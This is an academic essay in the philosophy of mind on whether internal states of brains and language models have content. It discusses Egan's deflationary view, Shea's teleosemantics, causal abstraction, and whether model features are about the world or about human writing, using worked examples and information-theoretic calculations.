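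Egan set out this view in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014) and developed it in a 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*. Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (2026) lists three claims: a state can be a representation without standing in any special relation to what it represents; the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none; and people always attribute content to a state for some purpose. Orlandi's review, *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), describes the view as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism.

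### Mathematical and cognitive content

Egan's simplest example is a machine that adds. Suppose we can match its physical states with numbers so that going into the state for $n$ and then the state for $m$ causes it to go into the state for $n+m$. Under this matching, its states represent numbers. Egan calls this mathematical content, and thinks that describing a mechanism as computing a function is the same as giving its inputs and outputs mathematical content.

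David Marr's 1982 theory of vision includes a filter that takes the light intensities $I$ across the retinal image and computes

$$\nabla^2 G * I$$

Here $G$ blurs the image slightly and $\nabla^2$ takes a second derivative, so the output changes sign wherever the brightness changes sharply, which is often at the edge of an object. But Marr considered the mathematical description the theoretically important one, and edges don't appear in it. The same device could smooth a signal from the ear, and it would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently.

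Egan's other main example is Shadmehr and Wise's 2005 theory of how people reach for things. The brain works out the hand's location $X_{ee}$ from the joint angles and signals from the muscles, and subtracts it from the target's location:

$$X_{dv} = X_t - X_{ee}$$

It then converts the difference into changes in joint angles. A sailor who knew the positions of his ship and a buried treasure relative to his home port could find his course by the same subtraction.

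Egan calls "edge", "light intensity" and "position of the hand" cognitive contents. They are specific to an ability, such as seeing or reaching, and are part of the gloss.

The theory itself still has to include an ecological component, meaning general facts about the organism's normal surroundings. One is that sharp changes in brightness at several scales at once usually come from a physical boundary in the scene. Marr's formula and these facts together explain how the filter helps an animal to see. Calling the filter's output a representation of an edge adds no further cause, but it connects the formula to the ability that the scientist wanted to explain. Theorists often replace commonsense concepts with their own, and Egan argues in *Explaining representation* that they must then "double back" and show that they have answered the commonsense question.

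Error is also part of the gloss. In dim light, a shadow may produce the output that an edge normally produces. The filter still computes its usual function, and the result is a mistake only relative to the task of seeing what is where.

### Why no relation picks out one content

When something small and dark moves in front of a frog, a state in its visual system makes it snap out its tongue. Most such things are flies, and flies are food. The state therefore covaries with flies, food and small dark moving things, and which snaps are mistakes depends on which of these it represents. Egan thinks the content a scientist assigns to the state depends on what the scientist is explaining. "Fly" suits an explanation of the frog's place in its environment, "food" an explanation of how the process helps it survive, and "small dark moving thing" an explanation of how the mechanism works.

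Dretske and Fodor treated such cases as a reason to look for a better relation between a state and its object. Egan concludes that no natural relation is likely to pick out a single content. A state has both near and distant causes, and a set of states shares its structure with many different sets of things. She agrees with Ramsey that a state needs more than the right causes, since a structure that tracked edges but played no part in seeing would not have the content "edge". But facts about use also leave several candidates, and the scientist's purposes have to select among them.

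Convenience is one of these purposes. A theorist may describe a state by a proximal cause, such as a discontinuity in the image, if its distal causes are too varied to name easily. Egan describes a visual mechanism whose states covary with edges on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of a physical duplicate covary with shadows and help its owner to see just as well. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that includes both edges and shadows. This is scientifically acceptable, but readers need an appendix to relate "edgedows" to their original questions. In Egan's story, the book sells badly and the publisher returns to a separate interpretation for each planet.

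### One unit with two glosses

An invented unit in a language model raises the same choice. Its input is the activation $\mathbf{h}$ at the last word before a verb, and it computes

$$a = \max(0,\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)$$

The unit then adds $a\mathbf{v}$ to the running total from which the model predicts the next word. Suppose $b=-1$, and $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ is 3 after "The keys to the cabinet" and −3 after "The key to the cabinets". The unit's activity is then 2 after the first phrase and 0 after the second. Suppose also that each increase of 1 in activity adds 1 to the log-odds of "are" over "is". An activity of 2 then multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

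So far this describes only arithmetic on vectors, and a unit in an image network could perform the same operation. A theory like Egan's would explain why the operation helps the model predict text by adding that English verbs agree with their subjects and that $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ tends to be high after plural subjects.

A researcher who looked at the passages that activate this unit would probably label it "fires on plural subjects". But "fires when a plural verb comes next" fits equally well, because in carefully edited sentences that continue with "is" or "are", both descriptions pick out the same cases. Interventions won't separate them either if the unit affects only the verb. Activating it after a singular subject makes "are" more probable, as one would expect whether the unit represents a plural subject or an upcoming plural verb.

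The two glosses differ on what counts as an error. Suppose a writer types "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", and the unit is active just before "is". The unit is correct if it represents the subject as plural but mistaken if it represents that a plural verb comes next, even though the computation is the same under both glosses.

On Egan's view, the choice of gloss depends on what the researcher wants to explain. A researcher studying how the model analyses sentences has a reason to prefer "plural subjects", while one studying why it printed "are" has a reason to prefer "a plural verb comes next". Evidence can still eliminate some glosses. "The writer is discussing several things" fits poorly if the unit is also active after "The scissors" in a passage about one pair. If the unit also made "they" more probable later in the passage, "plural subjects" would explain more of its effects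 than the gloss about verbs.

Measuring covariation would not settle what the unit represents. In text that contains a few such slips, the unit covaries slightly more with the subject than with the verb, so on a theory that content is whatever the unit covaries with most, the subject is a better candidate than the verb. But on the same theory, the exact words of the prompt are a better candidate than either.

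### Success and failure

Shea argues that objective facts determine which of these candidates is correct. His *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) begins with task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces reliably across different inputs and conditions. Evolution, learning, the organism's own survival or a designer's intentions must also explain why the system produces them. On Shea's account, a state represents a condition if the correlation between the two explains, without appeal to any further correlation, how the system performs its task function. The correlation between the frog's state and small dark things explains how the frog gets fed only if we add that such things are usually flies. The state therefore represents a fly or a nutritious flying object, and Shea allows that it may be unclear which.

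Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, replies that flies, food and small dark things all cause the frog's state, and that the frog exploits all three correlations. She argues that choosing the explanation that needs the fewest extra facts reflects a theorist's preference for simplicity. Shea answers that his test concerns what made the behaviour persist, not what causes the state. No frog survived because a fly was black, just as an object's volume may correlate with its mass without being what tips the scales.

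Shea has the stronger argument here, since what made a behaviour persist doesn't depend on anyone's interests. His test also seems to support one of the two glosses on the invented unit over the other. Training strengthened the unit's connections because "are" came next, and plural subjects mattered only because plural verbs tend to follow them. For a unit that acts directly on the output, this supports "a plural verb comes next". In a longer computation, an earlier state could still represent the subject, because Shea gives earlier states the contents that together make the final condition likely.

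It is less clear why the condition that made a behaviour persist should be the content. The theory of largest dependence also relies on an objective relation, and it implies that the content is the subject rather than the verb. Egan's example of the toad suggests that scientists sometimes have good reason to use a different standard from Shea's. Certain cells in a toad's brain respond to moving wormlike things, whether or not these are edible, and do not respond to food that looks different. In 2017 Karen Neander therefore took the cells' content to be a moving wormlike stimulus, which describes what they respond to better than "toad food" does.

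Shea also argues that content explains behaviour, because correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. On his view, a frog that snaps at a pellet gets no food because it has misrepresented the pellet. Egan thinks that the correlations already explain this failure. The frog's internal state responds to small dark moving things, most of which are flies, but this one was a pellet. For Egan, saying that the frog misrepresented the pellet is a convenient summary of these facts. Shea replies that correlations do not explain why catching a fly counts as success, whereas the history that made the behaviour persist does.

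Training a network reduces a measured error, so the standard of success is explicit. Egan can include that fact in her theory because it can be stated without attributing content to anything. Her explanation of the network's behaviour would then draw on the same causal facts as Shea's. Shea thinks any remaining dispute is about the word "representation". Egan denies that it is merely verbal, and the invented unit gives her some support, because one of its two glosses must be false on Shea's view, while both may be acceptable on hers.

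### Variables in a causal model

Work on causal abstraction gives realists a different argument. Geiger and colleagues hold that the content of a structure depends on which algorithm, if any, it helps to implement. If so, an interpretation of a state is justified when the state functions as a variable in a causal model that has passed testing.

They describe a small network with four inputs, which in the simplest case are each 0 or 1. The corresponding algorithm checks whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and whether those two results agree. Two hidden units in the network compute $\max(0, x_1-x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2-x_1)$, which are equal exactly when $x_1=x_2$. If a researcher replaces their values with those they would have on another input, the network's output changes just as the algorithm's would if its first result had changed. This is a good reason to interpret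 the pair as recording whether the first two inputs match.

But Geiger and colleagues also show that one can describe the same system with different variables. The new description keeps the algorithm's first answer and replaces its second with the final verdict. This loses no information, because the first answer and the verdict together determine the second answer. Yet in the new description, changing the first answer alone has no effect on the output, because the output depends only on the verdict. The choice of variables depends on which interventions one treats as basic.

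Egan's distinction suggests a further answer, that tests of a causal model can establish what function a network computes but not what the model's variables stand for outside the network. In a causal model of the invented unit, a variable $N$ is 1 when the unit is active, and setting it to 1 favours "are". The equations and interventions stay the same whether one reads $N$ as "the subject is plural" or as "a plural verb comes next". Even a complete formal interpretation would not settle what the variables stand for. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, interpret each position in a vector as a property and the vector as referring to an object, but they add that such an interpretation neither creates content nor explains why a given property is the correct one.

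A realist could extend the causal model to include the steps that produce the unit's activity. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* makes a similar proposal about brains, using a 2017 study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao. It argues that the system's own capacities to encode and decode information, not researchers' needs, constrain content. This would exclude many glosses on the invented unit but leave two, because what the unit encodes suggests the subject and what later computation decodes from it suggests the verb.

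### Whether the mathematics is independent of the gloss

Other critics argue that Egan's theory proper already depends on the content she assigns to the gloss. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir considers an electronic gate whose output voltage is high whenever either input is high. If high voltage means "true", the gate computes OR. If low voltage means "true", the same gate computes AND, because its output is low only when both inputs are low. Suppose the gate controls a robot arm with a pressure sensor on each side. The function that explains the arm's movement may then depend on whether high or low voltage represents pressure. If so, the gate's mathematical content depends on everyday content. In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin (2024) also argues that mathematical contents fail requirements that philosophers widely apply to any theory of content.

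This is a smaller problem for the arithmetic in a language model, because engineers designed the hardware so that its physical states stand for particular numbers. But it also arises when a researcher describes what a learned unit does. Suppose a unit is active if either of two nouns is plural and inactive if both are singular. A researcher could describe it as computing OR about plurals or AND about singulars, and Egan's distinction alone doesn't determine which description is right.

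Mace and Roskies object in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that scientists need content to find the structures that Egan considers real. An experimenter chooses a stimulus feature, looks for neural signals that correlate with it, provisionally treats one of them as representing it, and revises both choices as the work proceeds. Egan accepts this description of research in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, but holds that a provisional content can help a scientist find a structure without being part of the finished theory. For trained networks, the objection applies more strongly to probes than to sparse autoencoders.

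### Representation in AI research

The realist replies draw on cognitive science, so applying them to networks assumes that AI researchers use the same concept of representation. Nina Poth and Annika Schuster reject this assumption in *Mental, Scientific, and Artificial Representations* (2026). According to Sprevak and Fallon, Poth and Schuster argue that the concept in AI differs fundamentally from the concepts in cognitive science and scientific modelling with regard to semantic content, the ability to misrepresent, and use.

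The practices that Baker and colleagues describe make such a difference plausible. Computer scientists often use "represent" loosely, so that a hidden layer represents the network's input whether or not later layers use it. In this sense, a layer that loses information needed for the task represents the input poorly but not falsely.

If Poth and Schuster are right, an AI paper that reports a "representation of number" may imply much less than the same words would in a paper about a toad. Realists then cannot cite how often AI researchers use the word "representation" as evidence that networks have content in Shea's sense. This does not establish Egan's view, because researchers can adopt a more demanding concept, as Harding did by requiring that a representation be used and be capable of misrepresenting.

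### What covariation contributes

Egan concedes a good deal to informational theories. She regards the relation between a state and the stimulus it responds to as an essential part of the theory, and in her reply to Mace and Roskies she calls such stimulus variables "objective determinants of content, not content itself". Her theory therefore also uses the measurements that an informational theory relies on. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's responses to text and pictures are facts about the network, and they make "Eiffel Tower" a bad label for any purpose. But they fit both "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "writing about the Golden Gate Bridge", and on Egan's view a researcher may use either, depending on the question.

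A gloss can therefore be wrong, whether a person or a program wrote it. If the invented unit were also strongly active after "The news", which ends in "s" but takes "is", a researcher would have reason to replace both glosses with one about spelling.

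## Whether content reaches through human writing to the world

Unlike Egan's view, theories that allow only one correct answer require a choice between the bridge and writing about the bridge as the content. In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Iwan Williams (2026) describes the more general choice as whether a language model's activation patterns represent things like grapefruits and governments, or only words and syntactic structures.

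A network's state might be about strings of words, or about what people believe or say, whatever words they use, rather than about the world itself. An argument against the first possibility often does not rule out the second.

### Indirect links

Coelho Mollo and Millière give the most developed argument that content can reach the world. In the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, published in February 2026, they set two conditions. The state must stand in a suitable causal-informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection, through evolution, learning or training, must have given it the function of carrying that information. The second condition is meant to make error possible, as in Dretske's later theory.

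There is a good case that text-trained models meet the first condition. People write about cats because there are cats, and training on what they write shapes a model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein call this a long causal chain and see no reason why its length alone should prevent the activations from having content.

They add that a state needn't be an effect of what it represents. Their example, from Stampe, is a barometer. A fall in air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm that follows, so the reading represents a storm that did not cause it. A text-trained model could be in a similar position. Suppose it has a feature for the total solar eclipse of August 2027. The eclipse has not happened yet, so it has caused no writing. But the motions of the Earth and Moon that will cause it have already caused people to write about it, through astronomers' calculations.

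Common causes of this kind widen the range of things a state could be about, but they don't determine which one it is about. Just as the barometer's reading is a better guide to the air pressure than to the storm, the eclipse feature is a better guide to what astronomers have published than to the eclipse.

Humans also rely on indirect links. In a 2026 restatement of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that we learn about quarks and ancient cities through testimony, diagrams, instruments and books. Most people who think about enriched uranium have never been near any. Their thoughts are about uranium because other people's are, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think the same can be true of a model. In their view, a model can depend on humans for its link to uranium, as long as its states aren't about uranium only because somebody interpreted them that way. A chain of testimony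 meets this condition because it is not an interpretation.

The comparison shows that human intermediaries do not prevent content. It is less clear that content could come from intermediaries alone. Somebody who reads about uranium for the first time already has thoughts about metals, weights and places, and her own senses helped connect those thoughts to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a language model differs substantially from the biological case because it depends completely on mediation. Fodor's comparison of experts with instruments also leaves open whether intermediaries alone are enough.

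### What fine-tuning selects for

The second condition is harder to meet. In the first phase of training, a model's immediate task is to predict the next token, and its success depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this task the model's proximate function. They argue that fine-tuning gives the model further, "ultimate" functions that depend on the world.

Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers collect prompts, including factual questions with one true answer, and have the model answer each one several times. Human raters rank the answers by explicit norms, which usually include truthfulness. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted rewards. If an internal state survives this process because it helps the model give true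 answers, it has the function of carrying information about the relevant facts. When the model says something false, such a state may have misrepresented those facts.

This argument works even if the model is inaccurate. A model whose output is often made up could still have states with content about the world, like Usher's vulnerable animal with its frequent false alarms.

Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a language model's selection history gets its connection to the world from the human raters who reward its answers. He argues that selection-based theories became credible by explaining organisms that evolved to feed and flee. A fly nourishes a frog whatever anyone thinks about flies, but raters reward what they believe to be true, so a model gets no reward for a true answer that they think is false.

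Suppose raters are right about 90% of the questions in some field. A model whose states always matched the facts would please them 90% of the time, while one whose states always matched the raters' beliefs would please them every time. So if training favours either kind of state, it favours the kind that matches the raters' beliefs.

A defender could answer with an analogy. If a factory calibrates new thermometers against a reference thermometer that reads one degree too high, the new ones will read one degree too high as well. We would say that they measure the temperature wrongly, not that they measure the reference thermometer's reading correctly. Similarly, a model that has picked up its raters' mistakes would be wrong about the facts. Most people would describe the model this way, but the analogy relies on what the factory and its customers want thermometers for. Coelho Mollo and Millière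 aim to show that a model's states have content whatever its interpreters think, so the analogy helps them only if the developers' intentions count as part of the selection process rather than as an interpretation.

They also argue, more tentatively, that training on prediction alone can select for content about the world. There are vastly more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network that stored every description separately would need far more capacity than one that inferred the situation behind them and predicted from that. Training should therefore favour states that track the hidden causes of a text.

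That is plausible, but the nearest hidden cause of a text is what its writer believed. Nineteenth-century astronomers who believed in Vulcan, a planet that does not exist, wrote about its orbit, and a network that predicts their writing has to track their beliefs. Where writers are nearly always right, a network can predict their writing almost as well by tracking the facts, and nothing in its training would distinguish tracking the facts from tracking the writers' beliefs.

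Coelho Mollo and Millière's main evidence is Othello-GPT, whose record of the board persisted because it helped the model predict legal moves. They note that games are a special case because their rules are fixed. A more specific reason for caution is that a list of Othello moves completely determines the position on the board, so nobody could list the moves correctly and still be wrong about the position. For the version trained on randomly generated games, no physical board existed. The model's states do extend beyond the order of the moves to the resulting position, but this position is not a separate reality that the transcript might misdescribe.

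A third source of worldly functions is the prompt. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, could learn to match colour words with numerical colour codes from a few examples in a prompt, and its success depended on what the colours are like. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as learning even though the weights do not change. Any content acquired this way would disappear when the task ended.

### The octopus and the castaways

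In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands, who exchange messages by undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in their messages. It then cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. The octopus has never seen a tree or a coconut, and intuitively its replies have meaning only for the people who read them.

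Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version the castaways may never notice the change. The intuition then has to depend on the octopus's lack of contact with the islands, not on any mistake it makes.

Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure what the octopus represents. The octopus clearly carries information about the catapult, since it can predict what each castaway will say about it. They find it unclear whether the octopus has internal states that are structured like the catapult and affect its predictions, or whether any selection process shaped it to track catapults. But they reject the claim that it couldn't represent a catapult even in principle. Scientists form hypotheses about particles too small to see, based on the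 patterns those particles cause. A clever enough octopus could likewise form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce the messages it intercepts.

The case changes if what happens on the islands can affect the octopus. Suppose the castaways throw it a fish whenever a catapult built on its advice works. The octopus would then keep the habits of thought that lead to working catapults, and it seems less strange to say that some of its states are about catapults. This suggests that the original story is convincing partly because the octopus cannot see the islands and partly because what happens there does not affect it, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition would lead one to expect.

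Grindrod doubts that theories of mental content are the right ones to apply to language models. He argues that even if a model fails every plausible condition on mental content, the sentences it prints can be meaningful because they belong to an existing language. He therefore recommends judging models by theories of linguistic meaning. This may well be right about the printed sentences. But a feature is not a word in any language, so if Grindrod's approach is the only one available, features have no content.

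Dimitri Coelho Mollo, one of the defenders, also raised the doubt about human representations in *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a talk at the July 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP 2026). He thought it unlikely that the best theories of representation apply to current AI systems without changes. One could adapt them to accept links to the world that always pass through people, and selection by training instead of evolution. But one would then have to show that a model's states are about the world and not "just" about human representations of it, and that training selected those states because of conditions in the world and not because of how people represent those conditions.

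Coelho Mollo said that if neither can be shown, a model's states represent only how certain human populations represent things. He also considered a completely new theory for AI systems. Such a theory might still appeal to causes and selection, which would make it an adaptation of the old theories. If it didn't, it might have too little in common with them to justify borrowing the methods of cognitive science. He did not say which option is correct, but he left open a step that is assumed in the argument from fine-tuning.

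### Information lost on the way

A simple calculation shows why covariation alone tends to favour the text. Let $W$ be a fact with two equally likely values, such as whether a certain bridge is open or closed today. Let $T$ be what a text reports about it, and $F$ the state of a feature that responds to the text. Suppose that the text is right 90% of the time and that the feature registers the text correctly 95% of the time, whichever value is involved. The feature then agrees with the fact if both steps succeed, or if both fail and the errors cancel:

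$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

When two such variables disagree in a proportion $e$ of cases, their mutual information is $1 - h(e)$, where $h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$ is the uncertainty that remains. So

$$I(F;T) = 1 - h(0.05) \approx 0.71, \qquad I(F;W) = 1 - h(0.14) \approx 0.42$$

The feature shares 0.71 bits with the text and only 0.42 with the fact.

The data-processing inequality guarantees that the fact will never come out ahead in a chain like this one. One can count the information that the feature carries about the fact and the text together in two ways:

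$$I(T;F) + I(W;F \mid T) \;=\; I(W;F) + I(T;F \mid W)$$

The second term on the left is what the feature reveals about the fact to someone who has already read the text. It is zero, because the fact affects the feature only through the text. That leaves

$$I(T;F) = I(W;F) + I(T;F \mid W)$$

and since the last term can't be negative, the feature carries at least as much information about the text as about the fact. In the example, the last term is about 0.30 bits. This is what the feature reveals about the text to someone who already knows the fact, or in other words, about whether the writer made a mistake.

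A rule that gives a state whatever content it shares the most information with therefore assigns it content about the text. More reliable writers narrow the gap but don't reverse it. If the text were right 99% of the time, the feature would share 0.68 bits with the fact and still share 0.71 with the text. The two amounts are equal only if the feature carries no information about the text beyond what it carries about the fact, as when the writers never make mistakes.

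This doesn't show that the feature is about text, because the same inequality ranks the pattern on a zoo visitor's retina above the zebra. It is better to conclude that the rule is wrong. But without the rule, covariation gives no reason to prefer either the text or the world.

### Many wordings and many writers

One reply is that a feature is not sensitive to differences in wording. The bridge feature, for example, responds to text in several languages, so it might track the bridge better than it tracks any one string.

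That is correct, because a feature that responds alike to many wordings carries little information about whether any particular one occurred. Suppose the example has ten equally common ways to report that the bridge is open and ten to report that it is closed, and the feature responds alike to all ten in each group. The feature then shares only about 0.04 bits with whether a particular sentence occurred, compared with 0.42 bits with whether the bridge is open. With only two wordings for each report, the first figure rises to 0.23 bits.

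But all ten sentences report that the bridge is open, and the feature still shares 0.71 bits with what the text reports, whatever the wording. The reply rules out particular strings as the feature's content, but not the claim they express.

A stronger version of the reply is that a trained network has learned from documents by many writers, so one false document need not mislead it. Suppose three writers report on the bridge, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 97.2% of the time. The figures below assume that the feature registers the majority's report with 95% accuracy.

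| What the feature might track | Bits shared, one writer | Bits shared, three independent writers |
|---|---|---|
| The fact | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Any one writer's report | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| What most of the writers report | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With three writers, the feature tracks the fact better than it tracks any one writer, because the fact is what the reports have in common and their independent errors tend to cancel. For the same reason, a historian can learn more about a battle from several unreliable witnesses than from any one of them.

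The feature still carries more information about what most of the writers report than about the fact, as the inequality requires. The improvement also depends on the writers' errors being independent. If two of the writers copied the third, the three reports together carry no more information than one, and the feature's information about the fact falls back to 0.42 bits. Much writing on the internet repeats other writing, so a large number of documents may contain only a few independent observations. The reply therefore succeeds against the view that features are about strings or documents, but it does not rule out that the feature's content is "people generally say that the bridge is open" rather than "the bridge is open".

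### Matching structures

Another approach is to compare patterns of similarity rather than count bits. Red is more similar to orange than to green, and the word "red" may appear near "orange" in writing more often than near "green". If a model's states for colour words are related in similar ways, then they are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, and perhaps represent the colours for that reason, as a map represents a city.

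There is good evidence that such arrangements exist. In the 2022 experiment with colour codes, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 only shades of red as examples, and the model could then predict the codes for shades of blue. They also described small grids in text and gave the model examples of northerly and easterly positions, and it could then identify southerly and westerly ones. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the arrangement of colour words in text-only models partly matches that of colours in human perception. Gurnee and Tegmark's map of places in Llama-2 is further evidence.

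The difficulty is that one structure can match many things. Suppose that $f$ assigns each colour to an activation so that distances between activations equal differences between colours, $d(f(x), f(y)) = D(x,y)$. Suppose also that some rearrangement of the colours, $\rho$, leaves all those differences unchanged, as turning a perfectly even colour wheel by 90 degrees would. Then

$$d\big(f(\rho(x)),\, f(\rho(y))\big) = D(\rho(x), \rho(y)) = D(x,y)$$

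so a second assignment, which matches every activation with a different colour, fits exactly as well as the first. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structural conditions may therefore be insufficient on their own, and suggest combining them with others.

Human colour perception isn't perfectly even, so a real rotation would fit somewhat worse, but the matches found in models are only approximate too. Patel and Pavlick's grids illustrate the problem in practice. GPT-3 could follow the examples even when the experimenters had rotated the grid so that the direction words no longer had their usual positions. The model's arrangement of the directions was evidently useful in both cases, but the examples in the prompt determined which direction was which.

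A model can learn the structure of colours from text only if the words for colours are arranged like the colours. But then any structure in the model that matches the colours also matches the pattern of the words, so structural correspondence can't determine which of the two the model represents.

Iwan Williams concluded in 2025 that a structural correspondence between a model's states and the world is not enough for the states to represent it. The correspondence could be enough if the model exploited it in a way that explained the model's success at some task. Williams saw a challenge here, because a model that only receives and produces text does not seem to perform the right sort of task. Someone with a map succeeds by reaching a place in the city, whereas a text-trained model seems to succeed only by producing the right words about it. The appeal to structure therefore raises the same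 question as fine-tuning, namely whether anything beyond the text determines what counts as success.

### Convergence between models

Another argument compares different networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even when some learn from images and others from text. The name alludes to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, images and sentences are different shadows of the same objects.

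In their main test, Huh and colleagues gave pictures to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each item, they found its nearest neighbours in each model and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap with vision models was greater for language models that were better at predicting text. But the best scores were only about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and they left open whether that was strong or weak agreement.

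If the hypothesis is true, it counts against the view that a language model's states are only about strings. A vision model trained without text has no strings to represent, so what the two models share must come from something else. The obvious candidate is the scene that the picture shows and the caption describes.

In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that part of the reported convergence came from how it was measured. Some similarity measures give higher scores for larger networks even when the items compared are unrelated. One can estimate this effect by shuffling the items, so that captions no longer match their pictures, and measuring the similarity that remains. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for it, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the models still tended to place the same items near each other, though not at the same distances.

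This weakens the argument, but it still has some force. If a model trained on text and a model trained on images both represent gulls as similar to terns, something other than spelling must explain the agreement. But agreeing on which things are similar falls far short of sharing a model of reality.

Landau and Keren object that even perfect similarity would not determine what the states represent. The shared source might also be human, since people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, and they caption the things in a picture that interest them. If both models group gulls with terns, it may be because the birds are alike, or because people photograph and describe them in similar ways. Separating these explanations would require data that people had not selected, such as recordings from cameras placed at random.

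### Images, robots and instruments

Goldstein and Levinstein consider the doubts about text-trained models fragile because a model with the same architecture can also learn from images. If pictures of cats and the word "cat" produce similar activation patterns, the model can connect the word with how cats look.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about images. Linking a state that responds to "cat" with a state that responds to cat pictures connects two internal states, but leaves open what the second state is about. They illustrate this with an imaginary implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network trained to predict these recordings would have far richer data than a language model and would probably capture more of the world's structure. But it would still only be predicting records of other people's contact with things,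 so it would differ from a language model only in degree.

They apply the same reasoning to CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. They think CLIP is a poor candidate for having content about the world, despite its access to images, because its training rewards it only for finding the right caption. Oddly, this implies that a chatbot without visual input may represent dogs while a network that has processed millions of dog photographs does not. That could be a reason to doubt the second condition, at least in so strict a form. If a state that tracks edges in an animal's brain represents edges because it was useful for telling objects apart, it isn't obvious why a state that was useful for matching dogs with captions shouldn't represent dogs.

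Adding a robot changes little about a network's content if the robot's successes and failures do not change the network. In SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into simple actions for a robot to carry out, but the developers did not train the language model further on the results. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that its states have exactly the content they had before. They expect more from models whose training connects images and instructions directly with movements, such as RT-2, OpenVLA and Google's newer Gemini Robotics. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the system act successfully on objects.

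Developers trained RT-2 and OpenVLA largely to imitate recorded demonstrations, so a prediction counted as correct if it matched what the demonstrator did, whether or not the cup ended up on the shelf. Their training is therefore closer to text prediction than it first appears. A robot that tries the movement itself, and whose weights change according to where the cup ends up, meets the second condition much more clearly.

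Software tools allow something similar without a body. A language model may write a program, run it, and receive a reward if the program passes its tests. People wrote the tests, but they do not judge each result, and the program may fail in a way that none of them expected. A model may also ask a weather station for the temperature and receive a few digits that no writer composed. These digits are still text, so by the data-processing inequality the model's state carries at least as much information about them as about the temperature, but no human belief comes between the temperature and the digits. An ordinary web search, however, usually returns more human writing.

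Tools also make it less clear what has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it belongs to the language model, to a planning component, or to the whole system of model, memory and tools over time. A weather station could give the whole system a direct link to the temperature without changing any feature of the language model.

### What would settle the matter

Shea's test assigns content according to which correlation explains why a behaviour persisted, so its answer depends on how a model was trained. A model trained only to predict text succeeds when it matches what somebody wrote. A bridge described in that text helps explain the model's success only as the reason people wrote what they did. Fine-tuning on human ratings changes the standard to what people accept as true. When training rewards a model for writing a program that runs or getting a cup onto a shelf, success depends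 on what happens to the program or the cup. The case for content about the world is therefore strongest when the reward depends directly on events in the world. A single model may contain states shaped by each of these three kinds of training.

An experiment could test part of this. A researcher would need a subject on which raters share a predictable false belief and a measurement is also available. She could fine-tune one copy of a model on rewards from the raters and another on rewards from the measurement, then compare the same internal states in both on new questions where belief and fact differ. Training on planted false documents would let her choose the false belief in advance. If the states came to track the facts in the second copy but still tracked the raters' belief in the first, she would know what each kind of reward selects for. If the two copies remained alike, she would have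 reason to think that earlier training on text had determined what those states track, and that fine-tuning had mainly changed how the model uses them.

No such result would persuade someone who thinks that content requires the system's own contact with things, because the disagreement is about what content is. The best evidence on it comes from people. A person blind from birth learns a great deal about colours from what others tell her. Anyone who holds that a text-trained model's states can only be about what people say needs to explain why her thoughts about red are not just thoughts about other people's reports. The obvious explanation is that she has touched, heard and walked among the objects that others call red. If that is right, a little direct contact can be enough to make a great deal of what someone learns from testimony about the world itself, and it remains to be settled whether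 training on programs, instruments and robots gives a language model enough contact.

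## Which circumstances fix a feature's content

A state can covary closely with a condition in some circumstances and hardly at all in others, so an informational theory has to specify which ones count. Chalmers distinguishes theories partly by this choice. Teleological theories rely on correlations in the environment where a system evolved or learned, while informational theories rely more on correlations in its current environment.

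An invented example shows why the choice of circumstances matters. A fruit grower trains a network to judge from photographs whether a tomato is ripe, using labels from workers who tested each tomato by hand. Nearly all the tomatoes belong to varieties that turn red as they ripen, so ripeness and redness agree in 99% of the photographs. The grower then uses the network on a second farm, where some varieties stay yellow or green when ripe, others redden before they are ripe, and ripeness and redness agree only 60% of the time. On both farms, one state in the network is active exactly when the tomato is red.

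If the content of this state is "this tomato is ripe", the state is mistaken in 1% of the training cases and 40% of the cases on the second farm. If its content is "this tomato is red", it is never mistaken. When the network prints "ripe" for an unripe tomato that has reddened early, the printed word is wrong either way, because people gave the word its meaning. The state was already false if its content is "this tomato is ripe", but if its content is "this tomato is red", the state was true and the later layers made the mistake by treating a red tomato as a ripe one.

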